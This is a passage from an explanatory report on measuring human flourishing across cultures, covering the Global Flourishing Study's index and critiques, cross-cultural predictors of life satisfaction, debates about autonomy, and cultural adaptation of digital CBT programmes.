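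Researchers who want to include religion without settling these disputes can ask believers about their faith as one domain among several. This is useful in practice because people who attend religious services often report higher flourishing. But it treats God as one source of satisfaction alongside friends and health, which neither Aquinas nor al-Ghazali would accept. Researchers can instead openly build one tradition's account into the measure, as a Christian benchmark for AI assistants does, though people outside the tradition will reject the scores. The woman with the job offer faces the same choice when she looks for advice. If she believes that God wants her to stay with her parents, she learns little from hearing that people who move abroad are just as satisfied.

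## What the Global Flourishing Study measures and finds

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Byron Johnson, a social scientist at Baylor, a Baptist university, lead the Global Flourishing Study, the largest attempt to measure the goods that people of different faiths might agree on. It surveys the same adults every year. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the first wave, in which the polling company Gallup surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, counting Hong Kong as one. Samples ranged from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States, and Gallup weighted the answers so that each sample resembled the country's adult population. Mainland China joined later with 5,022 people. Together these places hold about 64% of the world's population, but none is a low-income country.

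Foundations with an interest in religion and science, including three Templeton foundations and the Fetzer Institute, paid for most of the work. The Templeton Religion Trust, one of these funders, puts the cost at $43.4 million in an infographic. Since April 2026 anyone has been able to download data from the first two waves without registering, according to the Institute for Global Human Flourishing's *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study Are Now Open* (2026). Researchers can get the third wave if they register their analysis plans first, and Gallup is collecting a fourth.

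### The twelve questions

VanderWeele and his colleagues define flourishing, roughly, as a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including the community and surroundings. Their index covers only the individual's part of this, because they expected cultures to agree more about a good life than about a good community or government. People rate two items from 0 to 10 in each of six domains, and the score is the average of the twelve ratings. For the two money questions, 10 means never worrying. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) reports a test of the index, done before the study began, on 8,873 people in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico.

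The table shows invented answers that the woman with the job offer might give a year after staying near her parents or a year after leaving.

| Domain | What people rate | If she stays | If she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life; how happy they usually feel | 7, 6 | 8, 7 |
| Health | Physical health; mental health | 8, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Meaning | Whether what they do is worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose | 9, 9 | 7, 7 |
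| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can always give up some happiness now for more later | 8, 10 | 8, 6 |
| Relationships | Contentment with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would like | 8, 7 | 6, 5 |
| Financial security | Freedom from worry about monthly expenses; about safety, food or housing | 3, 5 | 9, 9 |
| Average of the first ten | | 7.8 | 6.8 |
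| Average of all twelve | | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The two lives score the same when the index includes money, but staying scores a full point higher when it doesn't. VanderWeele and colleagues publish both versions because some people think money is part of flourishing and others think it is only a means to it. They describe the index as only an average and admit that any choice of items is somewhat arbitrary. But weighting the items equally implies that a one-point improvement in worry about rent makes up for losing a point of purpose, and many people would reject that trade.

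### Which countries score high and low

| Country | Average without money (rank of 22) | Average with money (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1) | 8.10 (1) |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2) | 7.64 (4) |
| Israel | 8.00 (4) | 7.87 (2) |
| India | 7.43 (12) | 6.87 (19) |
| United States | 7.18 (15) | 7.11 (12) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18) | 7.10 (13) |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 (20) | 6.79 (20) |
| Turkey | 6.59 (21) | 6.32 (21) |
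| Japan | 5.93 (22) | 5.89 (22) |

Including the questions about money changes the middle of the ranking but barely affects the top and bottom. With those questions included, the ten countries from Argentina (10th) to India (19th) lie within 0.27 of a point, so a small change in the questions can move a country several places. Indonesia, at the top, and Japan, at the bottom, differ by 2.2 points, an effect size (d) of about 1.4, but the two countries' scores still overlap by about half if they follow bell curves.

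Richer countries tend to do well on life evaluation and financial security, and less well on meaning, relationships and concern for others. *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) reports that Sweden came second for life evaluation but 19th for meaning. Across the 22 countries, average meaning falls as GDP per person rises.

The pattern concerns countries, and people within them don't simply follow it. People with at least 16 years of education averaged 7.35 on the full index, compared with 7.05 for those with eight years or less. On this evidence, a Kenyan who gets richer has no reason to expect a less meaningful life. VanderWeele and colleagues say they are not claiming that growth destroys meaning. They suspect that much of the divergence comes from the decline of religion in rich countries, but their first wave of data can't test this.

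### Whether Japan is really last

Japan had the lowest average of any country on about twenty measures, including purpose, gratitude and having a close friend. Japanese people often avoid the ends of rating scales, so their answers may understate how well they live. VanderWeele and colleagues argue that this habit doesn't fully explain Japan's low scores, because the same patterns appear on questions with only two possible answers.

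That reply deals with one habit but not with understatement. Someone who dislikes claiming too much for herself might answer 5 on a scale and also choose "no" when the only alternative is "yes". Two of the index's statements seem especially likely to draw modest answers, because agreeing means claiming to *always* promote good and to *always* be able to put off happiness. Japan did comparatively well on pain and on controlling worry, which could mean that Japanese people suffer less from them, or that they describe both good and bad things mildly. Ideals also matter. Most Japanese people in the survey by Krys and colleagues thought that even an ideal person would be less than very happy, so a score near 6 may be closer to what they want than it would be for a German.

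Statistical tests of the index support caution about all the country averages. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, report only partial measurement invariance. In every country, at least one question behaved somewhat differently than it did in the rest of the sample. Most of the study's other measures are single questions, which cannot be tested this way. The team therefore analyses each country separately before combining results, and warns readers not to rank countries by their averages. Comparing two groups of Kenyans is safer than comparing Kenyans with Swedes, though it can still mislead if the two groups use the scale differently.

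### Young adults

Across the 22 countries, flourishing stays at about 7.0 from age 18 to 49, then rises to 7.36 for people aged 80 or over. Older research had found a U-shape, with the middle-aged lowest, so VanderWeele and colleagues infer that young people are doing worse than they used to. The rise with age is clear in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Sweden and the United States. In Poland and Tanzania flourishing mostly falls with age, and India, Egypt, Kenya and Japan still have something like a U-shape.

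How reported happiness varies with age depends heavily on whether people answered by phone or online. Blanchflower and Bryson found in *Not Flourishing* (2025) that where Gallup used both methods, the young were happier than other age groups on the phone and less happy online. *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study* (2026), by Blanchflower, an economist at Dartmouth College, gives figures for five of these countries. Online, people's average evaluation of their lives rose from 6.77 for those under 25 to 7.32 for those aged 75 to 84. On the phone, it fell from 6.25 to 6.10 by early middle age, then reached 6.58 in the older group. Blanchflower suspects that young people tell interviewers they are happier than they are. If so, young people are unhappier than the pooled averages suggest.

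In *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (2026), VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues agree that whether people respond by phone or web probably affects their answers. They say they can't easily tell by how much, because Gallup did not assign people to phone or web at random. It used phones more in poorer countries and, within a country, to reach certain kinds of people. The samples of young people can also be small. Only 296 of the 38,312 Americans were aged 18 to 24, so the weighting counts each of them about nine times.

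### Religious attendance

People who never went to religious services averaged 6.86 on the twelve-question index in the first wave. Those who went a few times a year averaged 7.08, monthly attenders 7.21, weekly attenders 7.42, and those who went more than once a week 7.67. The gap between the first group and the last is 0.81 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. Across countries, it ranged from 2.33 points in Hong Kong to 0.15 in India, where the true difference could be zero. Frequent attenders also reported slightly more pain and suffering.

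These averages don't adjust for other differences between people. Attending religious services might help people by giving them friends, a purpose and support when they are in trouble. But people in good spirits and good health also find it easier to attend every week, and someone whose marriage has collapsed may stop going. VanderWeele and colleagues accept that the gradient alone cannot separate these explanations.

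The researchers looked to childhood for better evidence. People who remembered attending religious services weekly at about age 12 scored 0.27 higher on flourishing as adults than those who had never attended, after the researchers allowed for family finances, abuse, childhood health, relationships with parents and several other factors. An unmeasured influence could fully account for this difference only if it made both weekly attendance and later flourishing about 1.6 times as likely. In Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania the estimates were slightly negative, though all three could be zero. The estimates also rely on memory, which may be biased. Adults who are religious now may overstate how often they attended as children, and adults who are doing well may remember their childhoods more kindly.

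VanderWeele also compares countries, noting that Israel has fairly high religious attendance and high flourishing for a rich country, while Japan has the lowest attendance and the lowest flourishing. Two countries are weak evidence, and religion probably doesn't explain most of the differences between nations. Even if every Indonesian attended more than once a week and no Japanese person ever did, the average gradient would account for only 0.8 points of the 2.2-point gap in flourishing between Indonesia and Japan.

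### What following the same people adds

Surveying people twice helps researchers examine whether a characteristic came before an outcome. Padgett and colleagues describe a shared method for this, called an outcome-wide design. A team picks one variable from the first wave, such as forgiveness, and estimates how well it predicts 56 outcomes in the second, from life satisfaction to smoking. In each country, the team compares people who are alike on 17 characteristics, including age, education, marital status and childhood circumstances, and then combines the results across countries. It also controls for principal components, which are scores that summarize many other variables.

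Each team must report all 56 results, so it cannot publish only the favorable ones, and every team uses the same controls. The drawback is that nobody tailors the analysis to a particular outcome. Padgett and colleagues also found, in a trial run on people's sense of mastery over their lives, that results could change with the number of principal components.

A two-wave study of attendance at religious services would need to compare people who were doing equally well at the start. Most people's well-being changes little in a year, so if happy people attend more often, attenders would still be happier at the second wave, and attendance would seem to predict flourishing even if it had no effect. In August 2026, VanderWeele and colleagues gave examples of published two-wave papers on forgiveness, balance in life, suffering and charitable giving, but none on attendance. A third wave allows a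 stronger test, in which researchers see how people who began or stopped attending between the first two waves fare in the third. The team plans to release a collection of papers using three waves in January 2027.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. VanderWeele and colleagues cite long-running studies, mostly Western, in which religious attendance seems to improve well-being. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective*, a study of New Zealanders, tested 24 outcomes and found support for an effect on only some of them.

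Many participants have also dropped out. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.0% of first-wave participants answered the second wave and 53.6% answered the third. Retention at the second wave was 90.5% in China, 32.4% in Brazil and 23.5% in Hong Kong. Those who left were on average more than eight years younger than those who stayed and had less schooling, but their flourishing had been only 0.10 lower. Weighting can correct for differences that Gallup measured, but not for unmeasured changes since the first wave, such as a bereavement or a loss of faith. In Hong Kong, where religious attendance was associated with the largest difference in flourishing, only 390 of the 3,012 first-wave participants answered the third wave, which leaves few people for studying why.

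### Whether six domains favour one picture of a good life

The anthropologist Sarah Willen and her co-authors argue in *Who gets to define flourishing?* (Willen, Williamson and Walsh, 2025) that religious commitments shaped how VanderWeele's group at Harvard defined and measured flourishing, and so will shape its findings and policy advice. The group's own writing gives this some support. It divides mental well-being into emotional, cognitive and volitional parts, following an old division of the mind into emotions, intellect and will, for which it cites Aquinas among others. In *Empirical Science Can't Define Flourishing—But It Has a Role*, VanderWeele urges Christians to seek as broad a consensus as possible with other traditions, one that "arises out of a Christian vision". He wants to stop people reducing well-being to wealth and health.

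A Christian origin doesn't make the questions bad, and none of the twelve mentions God. VanderWeele and colleagues left spiritual well-being out of the index because the world's religions disagree about it. In *Flourishing in critical dialogue* (2023), VanderWeele, Case and colleagues agreed with Willen's group that the field needs more attention to culture, power and justice, and more research that isn't based on questionnaires. But congregations teach people to look for a purpose, do good and put off pleasure, all of which raise scores on the index. The choice of domains may therefore explain part of the link between attendance and higher scores. It can't explain all of it, since frequent attenders also do better on happiness and on most of the study's other measures.

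Financial ties may be another reason for suspicion. Several funders have a long-standing interest in religion, VanderWeele reports consulting fees from the company Flourishing Solutions International, and Harvard shares revenue from a licence with Gloo, a technology company that has built a benchmark for AI assistants around similar domains. But the team registered its analyses before seeing the data, and Blanchflower, a critic of the study, exactly reproduced the averages published in the country papers.

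His own complaint is almost the opposite of Willen's. He counts 100 papers from the team, about one a week, on 68 overlapping variables, and thinks two might be enough. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that average life evaluation rises with national income while meaning falls, which could not happen if both measured the same thing. This is a good answer for comparisons between countries, but it doesn't show that all 68 variables are distinct.

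The domains also leave out much of what earlier sections described. Both relationship questions ask whether the respondent is content with her relationships, not whether her parents are well or whether she has treated them as she should. Someone who neglected her family without minding could score 10 on both. The wider survey, which more than 150 scholars commented on in draft, includes questions about balance, inner peace and belonging, but the answers don't count towards the index.

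VanderWeele and colleagues concede that Western perspectives still shape the questions, and that a badly chosen question would damage the results in every country. They suggest adding questions designed for each culture. According to the Human Flourishing Program's *The Global Flourishing Study Is Now a Global Resource*, the team is also preparing AI-assisted interviews with about 3,000 of the study's American participants, and is considering smaller sets of interviews in Sweden and Japan. Participants would describe their lives in their own words, which could show whether a Japanese score of 5 and an American score of 7 reflect different lives or only different ways of talking about them.

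## What predicts life satisfaction, everywhere and in particular cultures

A country's average score doesn't show what would make a particular life there better. The woman with the job offer might want to know whether satisfaction is more closely linked to earning well or to a good home life, and whether the answer is the same in her country as in others. To answer such questions, researchers look for predictors, which are things associated with higher life satisfaction among people in the same country. A predictor need not be a cause, since being satisfied may itself help people earn more and get on better with their families.

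### Mattering everywhere and mattering equally

It is easy to confuse two claims about a factor such as money. One is that people with more money are more satisfied in every culture. The other is that a given amount of extra money goes with the same amount of extra satisfaction in every culture. Researchers can test both with a regression, an equation that predicts one measure from others:

S = b₀ + b₁F + b₂C + b₃(F × C) + error

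Researchers estimate b₀ to b₃ from data using the equation S = b₀ + b₁F + b₂C + b₃(F × C) + error, where S is a person's life satisfaction, F is the factor, and C is a feature of the person's culture, such as how individualist it is. The error is the part of S that the equation doesn't predict. The F × C term allows the relationship between the factor and satisfaction to be stronger in some cultures than in others. The slope, b₁ + b₃C, is the number of extra points of satisfaction that go with one extra point of F. The factor matters everywhere if the slope is above zero in every culture, and it matters equally everywhere if b₃ is zero.

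In an invented example, F is how satisfied people are with themselves, from 0 to 10, and C is 0 for a collectivist country and 1 for an individualist one. The coefficients are b₀ = 4.6, b₁ = 0.2, b₂ = −1.2 and b₃ = 0.3. In the collectivist country the slope is 0.2, so predicted life satisfaction is 5.4 for someone who rates themselves 4 and 6.2 for someone who rates themselves 8. In the individualist country the slope is 0.5, and the predictions are 5.4 and 7.4. Higher self-satisfaction goes with higher life satisfaction in both countries, but the slope is two and a half times as steep in the individualist one.

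When a study covers many countries, researchers usually estimate how strongly a factor predicts life satisfaction in each one (the slope), then check whether wealth or individualism predicts which slopes are steep. The number of countries limits this check more than the number of people does, because 100,000 people in ten countries still give only ten slopes. A study that finds no difference between cultures may therefore have included too few countries to detect one.

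Older studies compared countries by correlations instead of slopes, and correlations can be misleading. Suppose an extra point of satisfaction with oneself goes with a 0.4-point gain in life satisfaction in two countries, but satisfaction with oneself varies twice as much in one of them. With typical amounts of error, the correlation could be 0.47 in that country and 0.26 in the other.

### Predictors that most countries share

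Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) used Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries to test whether well-being is linked to meeting basic human needs, which they grouped as food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. People whose needs were met reported higher well-being in every region. Food and shelter had the strongest link with how people judged their lives, while social support and respect had the strongest links with pleasant feelings.

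The results only partly supported the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who argued that people turn to love and self-respect once they have food and safety. People tended to meet the basic needs first. But meeting a need such as social support went with higher well-being whether or not the others were met, so poor people with friends tended to report higher well-being than poor people without them. Tay and Diener relied on short, mostly yes-or-no questions about each need, and their data can't show that meeting the needs caused the higher well-being.

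*Cross-Cultural Correlates of Life Satisfaction and Self-Esteem* (Diener and Diener, 1995) had earlier found the same pattern among 13,118 students in 31 countries, who rated parts of their lives from "terrible" to "delightful". Satisfaction with oneself correlated with life satisfaction at 0.47, satisfaction with friends at 0.39, with finances at 0.37 and with family at 0.36. The correlation for satisfaction with oneself was statistically significant in 59 of 62 groups, counting women and men in each country separately.

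More recent data confirm that money and close relationships matter widely. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 56,968 adults in 65 nations. Feeling more financially secure than others of the same age was the best predictor, accounting for about 9% of the variation in life satisfaction within national groups. Being married or in a committed relationship accounted for about 1%, and education and living in a city for almost nothing. But the study estimated a single effect of financial security across all the nations, so its results can't show whether money matters equally everywhere.

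The World Happiness Report (2026) uses a similar shared equation to predict national averages on the ladder from 0 to 10. It covers 155 countries from 2005 to 2025, and its six factors account for about 76% of the variation. The predicted changes in this table follow from its coefficients:

| Change in a country | Predicted change in average life evaluation |
|---|---|
| Income per person doubles | +0.21 |
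| 10 percentage points more people have someone to count on | +0.28 |
| Healthy life expectancy rises by five years | +0.18 |
| 10 points more are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives | +0.15 |
| Perceived corruption rises by 10 points | −0.07 |
| Generosity, adjusted for income, rises by 10 points | +0.03 (not statistically significant) |

Some of these links probably run both ways, since happier people tend to live longer and trust others more. People in a good mood might also give more positive answers to every question. To check for this mood effect, the researchers split each country's respondents at random and used one half's answers about support, freedom, generosity and corruption to predict the other half's life evaluations. The coefficients fell by less than 6%.

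The equation works less well for some regions. Latin American countries average about half a point above its predictions, perhaps because of their family life, and East Asian countries fall slightly below. The 76% refers to differences between national averages. These factors predict much less for individuals, because most of the variation in satisfaction is between people in the same country.

### Self-esteem and money

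Diener and Diener found that satisfaction with oneself was more strongly linked to life satisfaction in individualist countries. The size of the link correlated at 0.53 with a country's individualism, for both women and men, and adjusting for how much answers varied within each country barely changed the result. The pattern had large exceptions, such as South Korea, where the link was as strong (0.61 for women and 0.57 for men) as in the United States (0.60 and 0.56). In India it was 0.08 among 83 women but 0.40 among 151 men, which shows how unreliable small samples can be. The study also measured self-esteem with only a single rating of satisfaction with oneself.

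The link between family and life satisfaction was about equally strong everywhere, and the link between friends and life satisfaction was stronger in individualist countries. Both findings contradicted the prediction that family and friends would matter more in collectivist countries.

Oishi, Diener and colleagues (1999), in *Cross-Cultural Variations in Predictors of Life Satisfaction*, used slopes and accounted for how precisely each country's slope could be estimated. They also tried to separate the effects of wealth and individualism, which is hard because rich countries tend to be individualist (the two correlated at 0.64 to 0.75 in their data). They drew on Maslow's theory and on a rival idea that people give more weight to the parts of life their culture values.

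Among 6,782 students in 39 countries, one extra point of satisfaction with oneself on a seven-point scale went with about 3.0 extra points on the Satisfaction With Life Scale in the United States and 0.8 in China, on a scale with a range of 30 points. The slope was steeper in richer countries and in more individualist ones. When the researchers considered both factors at once, wealth still clearly predicted the slope, but individualism passed only a lenient, one-sided test. The early finding about self-esteem therefore held, though differences in wealth may explain some of the variation that seemed cultural.

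The evidence on money is less consistent. A 1995 study found a somewhat stronger link between financial satisfaction and life satisfaction in poorer countries. Oishi and colleagues found the same among 54,446 adults in 39 nations, but not among students, perhaps because students in poor countries usually have enough to eat. Weiting Ng and Ed Diener (2014) found the opposite in Gallup data from 838,151 people in 158 nations: financial satisfaction had a stronger link with well-being in richer countries. A general rule that money matters more to the poor therefore looks doubtful, at least for satisfaction with one's finances. Ng and Diener did find that financial satisfaction strongly predicted life evaluation overall.

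In the adult survey, satisfaction with home life predicted life satisfaction more strongly than satisfaction with finances did. Across the 39 nations, one extra point of satisfaction with home life went with 0.50 more points of life satisfaction on average, compared with 0.35 for finances. The increase for home life was larger in richer nations and did not depend on how individualist a nation was.

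### Feelings and what people ought to feel

People may rate their lives by how they have been feeling or by whether their lives are as they ought to be. *The Shifting Basis of Life Satisfaction Judgments across Cultures* (Suh, Diener and colleagues, 1998) compared these two influences using two data sets covering 62,446 people in 61 nations. In the larger set, interviewers asked people in 43 nations whether they had experienced each of ten feelings in the past few weeks, such as being particularly excited or interested in something. To measure norms, the researchers asked students how satisfied an ideal person should be.

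Feelings predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualist nations, and the strength of this link correlated with individualism at about 0.5 in both data sets. Feelings were much better predictors than norms in individualist cultures, while the two predicted life satisfaction about equally well in collectivist cultures. Norms also vary between cultures. *Subjective Well-Being Across Cultures* (Suh and Oishi, 2011) reports that Brazilian students rated the desirability of positive emotions at 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 for Chinese students.

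The result for norms is harder to interpret than the result for feelings, because people's habits in using rating scales affect their answers about both themselves and the ideal person. If these habits vary more among people in collectivist countries, norms would seem to predict satisfaction better there even if people didn't consider norms when judging their own satisfaction.

Later studies also link feelings to life satisfaction, but they suggest that individualism only partly explains how much feelings matter. Kuppens, Realo and Diener (2008) surveyed 8,557 people in 46 nations and found that unpleasant feelings mattered more to life satisfaction in individualist nations. How much pleasant feelings mattered depended on whether a nation emphasised self-expression or survival. Kööts-Ausmees, Realo and Allik (2013) found that feelings were also the best predictors of life satisfaction among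 40,487 people in 21 European countries. Mohsen Joshanloo found that feelings matter less in religious countries. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he suggests that these countries have adopted fewer of the secular ideas that equate living well with feeling good.

Norms also influence people in individualist cultures. *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* compared European Canadians with East Asians. The European Canadians were more likely to think it appropriate to feel and show positive emotions, which predicted a more positive view of their own lives and so higher satisfaction. The effect was small (d = 0.16). *Which cultural dimensions predict variations in emotional conformity* (Smith, 2025) retested a claim that people in individualist cultures are more alike in their emotions. Among 6,168 people in 28 nations, the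 claim held for pleasant feelings but not for unpleasant ones. So a person who judges her life by her feelings may still be following her culture's norms about how to feel.

### Whether autonomy is a universal need

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with others). Critics have focused on autonomy, which they suspect is a Western value and not a human need. Oishi and colleagues pointed out that in interdependent cultures, achieving a goal often means meeting one's parents' expectations. They read the theory as treating this as an outside motive, which should bring no well-being. They also found that satisfaction with one's freedom was more strongly linked to life satisfaction in individualist nations, but the difference was no longer clear after they controlled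 for income.

Defenders reply that the critics have confused autonomy with independence. In their theory, a person acts autonomously when she endorses her reasons for acting, whether or not she acts alone. The woman with the job offer would be acting autonomously if she stayed because she believes in caring for her parents, but not if she stayed because she dreads her aunts' remarks. Leaving would make her more independent of her family, but it would be autonomous only if she left for reasons she endorses, rather than because her colleagues would think her timid if she stayed.

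To measure autonomy in this sense, researchers ask people why they do something. A common scoring method multiplies people's ratings of four reasons by fixed weights and adds the results. The weights are −2 for pressure from others, −1 for guilt, +1 for thinking the act important, and +2 for feeling that it fits one's deepest values. Suppose two daughters who have both stayed at home rate these reasons, in that order, from 1 to 5. One gives 2, 2, 5 and 4 and scores 7, while the other gives 4, 5, 3 and 2 and scores −6. They could still get the same score on a questionnaire about independence.

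Studies that use this definition have mostly found that autonomy matters across cultures. Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003) asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs, some individualist and some collectivist. People who endorsed their reasons had higher well-being in all four countries. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfying each of the three needs independently predicted well-being, with no clear difference between the countries. Even people who said they did not much want autonomy had higher well-being when they had it. But each study covered only four countries, too few to rule out moderate differences, and the participants were mostly young and educated.

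Iyengar and Lepper (1999) had American children solve puzzles chosen by the children themselves or by someone else. White American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had chosen. This is good evidence that having a choice matters less in some families, but it doesn't show that the Asian American children were acting against their will, since they may have been glad to do what their mothers wanted. Bao and Lam (2008) found support for this interpretation in Hong Kong. When children felt close to the adult who chose for them, having a choice made no difference to their motivation, but their engagement in class still depended on whether they endorsed their reasons for working.

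Results for independence itself are mixed. *Not All Forms of Independence Are Created Equal* (2021) found that people in four cultures who scored higher on a single overall measure of independence had higher self-esteem and were more satisfied with their lives. When the researchers divided independence into seven parts, the links between the parts and well-being differed across samples. Seeing oneself as different from others was linked to higher self-esteem only in the American sample, and relying on oneself only in the Romanian one. The link between making one's own decisions and life satisfaction also varied.

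Sánchez-Rodríguez, Vignoles and colleagues (2023) found that the link between making one's own decisions and life satisfaction did not depend on a country's wealth or religious heritage. The link could still vary between countries for other reasons. Religious heritage did affect the link between life satisfaction and expressing oneself rather than preserving harmony, and there was no clear link in countries with a Muslim heritage.

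The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. People seem to do better nearly everywhere when they endorse what they are doing, while the benefits of deciding alone, standing out or speaking up vary more. But if a daughter who willingly obeys her parents counts as autonomous, as the defenders hold, the theory gives little guidance on how much freedom she should have. It may also be hard to tell from her answers whether she is convinced or resigned, since someone with no alternative may persuade herself that she never wanted one.

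### Whether the scales work alike in every country

When a questionnaire works differently across countries, it distorts some of these findings more than others. If modesty lowers every answer in a country by the same amount, it changes b₀ or b₂ but not b₁ or b₃, so it distorts country rankings but not the slopes for money or self-esteem. If people in a country squeeze their answers towards the middle of the scale, the slopes also flatten, which will show up in b₃ as an apparent cultural difference in what matters.

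Swami and colleagues tested the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 40 languages. It met the standard for comparing slopes (metric invariance), though only narrowly across nations until they excluded three samples. It clearly failed the stricter standard for comparing averages (scalar invariance). An index of model fit fell by 0.108, when they would have accepted a fall of about 0.010. All five statements worked alike in only seven of 72 national groups. In a review of 11 earlier cross-country studies, ten had also failed to reach the stricter standard.

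The least comparable statement was "The conditions of my life are excellent", perhaps because people can be satisfied without excellence or because the word is hard to translate. People may also have different things in mind when they think about life satisfaction. In one study that Swami and colleagues cite, Germans talked about basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions such as a high income. In another, older men in Britain linked life satisfaction to contentment, and older men in India linked it to closeness with their children.

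To compare averages anyway, the team assumed that two statements, "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life", worked alike everywhere, and let the other three vary. French-speaking Canadians, Israelis and Bosnians then ranked near the top, and Taiwanese, Japanese and Ukrainians near the bottom. But if restraint lowered Japanese answers to both statements equally, this method would still count it as dissatisfaction. The samples were also not representative, and some groups answered on a five-point scale by mistake, so the researchers converted their answers.

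The scale failed the stricter standard even between languages within the same country, in all six countries where people answered in more than one language. Comparisons are safer among people who share a language. Joshanloo (2022), in *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, tested the Dutch version on 5,369 people in the Netherlands and found that it worked the same way for people of different genders, ages, education levels and national backgrounds.

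Researchers need comparable measures of the predictors as well as of life satisfaction. Most studies of self-esteem and freedom across cultures used one question for each, so nobody can test whether "satisfaction with yourself" meant the same thing to students in Tanzania and Norway. If the question was noisier or poorly translated in one country, self-esteem would have a weaker measured link with life satisfaction there and seem less important.

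The World Happiness Report also relies on a single question, the ladder, and compares national averages. A regional habit of answering high or low could therefore explain part of Latin America's surplus or East Asia's shortfall. The rankings are imprecise too, because sampling error alone gives several countries in the middle of the list a plausible range of more than 25 places.

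## Adapting digital mental-health programmes to a culture

If the things that go with a satisfying life differ between cultures, help designed for one culture may work less well in another. Mental-health researchers are best placed to test this, because they can randomly assign people to different kinds of help and measure their symptoms. Relief from depression is only one part of well-being, but most people in any culture would want it. Much of the recent work concerns digital programmes, which people follow on a phone or computer with little or no contact with a therapist. Most of these teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do each day.

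### Surface and deep adaptation

Public-health researchers distinguish two levels of adaptation. Surface adaptation matches a programme's language, names, pictures and means of delivery to its users. Deep adaptation also accounts for what users think causes their distress, what they expect to relieve it, and how family, religion and history affect whether they seek help.

Suppose the woman with the job offer has turned it down and now sleeps badly and feels low. A programme adapted only on the surface might tell her, in her own language, a story about a character with a familiar name. A deeply adapted one might use her community's word for her trouble, which may not be "depression", and ask how her recovery would help her parents as well as what she wants for herself.

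A change to a programme's images can reflect how people in a culture view distress. The World Health Organization offers a digital programme for depression called Step-by-Step. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* (Nittas, Daniore and colleagues, 2024) reports that Filipino psychologists, consulted about a version for Filipinos working abroad, suggested removing the pictures of doctors because they made ordinary distress look like an illness, which carries a stigma. In China, people consulted about adapting the programme thought it would work better as a tool for managing stress or doing well in studies.

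Many teams use a checklist called the ecological validity model. It has eight headings: language, people, metaphors, content (such as customs and values), concepts, goals, methods and context (Naderbagi, Loblay and colleagues, 2024, *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions*).

### One programme from start to finish

The company SilverCloud offers Space from Depression and Anxiety, an online CBT course for adults. It has seven modules, and six fictional characters illustrate the exercises with their own stories. Albor, González and colleagues (2024) describe how they adapted it for university students in Colombia and Mexico in *Cultural Adaptation and User Satisfaction of an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Program*.

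A team of Mexican clinical psychologists began by reviewing the Spanish version. They looked up names that were common in both countries in the 1990s, so Sean became Santiago and Allison became Valentina. They chose new photographs of people who looked like Latin American students and added local emergency numbers. They also rewrote some of the stories. Sean had just bought a house with his wife when he injured his back at work, while Santiago came from a small town and had lost his self-esteem after years of bullying at school.

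The team then consulted nine students, six Mexicans and three Colombians. The students rated ten stories for how believable they were and how much they identified with them, and discussed them in two online groups. They found the stories fairly believable but identified with them less. Of their 218 comments, 126 were about language and 50 were about concepts, especially how people express emotion. One student would not use "hurt" for a feeling because it suggested a physical injury, so the team changed it to "upset". A Colombian student assumed that a character who had left his "community" was Indigenous, so the team changed the word to "region".

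After these discussions, the psychologists dropped the two stories that the students had rated lowest, about an older student and a student with a serious illness, and made the rest less formal. They left the therapeutic exercises unchanged. Adapters call this fidelity, and it matters because the evidence that a programme works applies only to the parts they keep.

Finally, 765 students with symptoms of depression or anxiety used the adapted programme in a clinical trial. At least 87% of those who rated each module found it interesting, relevant, useful and helpful. But 692 students rated the introductory module and only 82 rated the last one, so many less satisfied students may have left without rating the later modules. Albor and colleagues say that a separate paper showed that the programme was effective. An earlier version for Colombian students, which covered only depression, had also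 done much better than a waiting list.

These results don't show that the adaptation helped, because all 765 students received the adapted programme, with or without weekly written feedback from a supporter. Albor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their satisfaction ratings. Many of the changes had more to do with being a student than with being Colombian or Mexican. A student in Ohio, for example, might identify more easily with Santiago's troubles at school than with Sean's back injury.

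### What a waiting list cannot show

Many trials of adapted programmes compare them with a waiting list or with the care people would have received anyway, so they can't show whether the adaptation itself helped. Suppose that depression scores fall by 6 points among people who use an adapted programme and by 2 points among people on a waiting list. The programme has then helped by 4 points, but the trial's results would be the same however well the original version would have worked. If the original would also have lowered scores by 6 points, the adaptation added nothing. If it would have lowered them by only 3, the adaptation was responsible for most of the benefit, and if by 8, the adaptation made the programme less effective.

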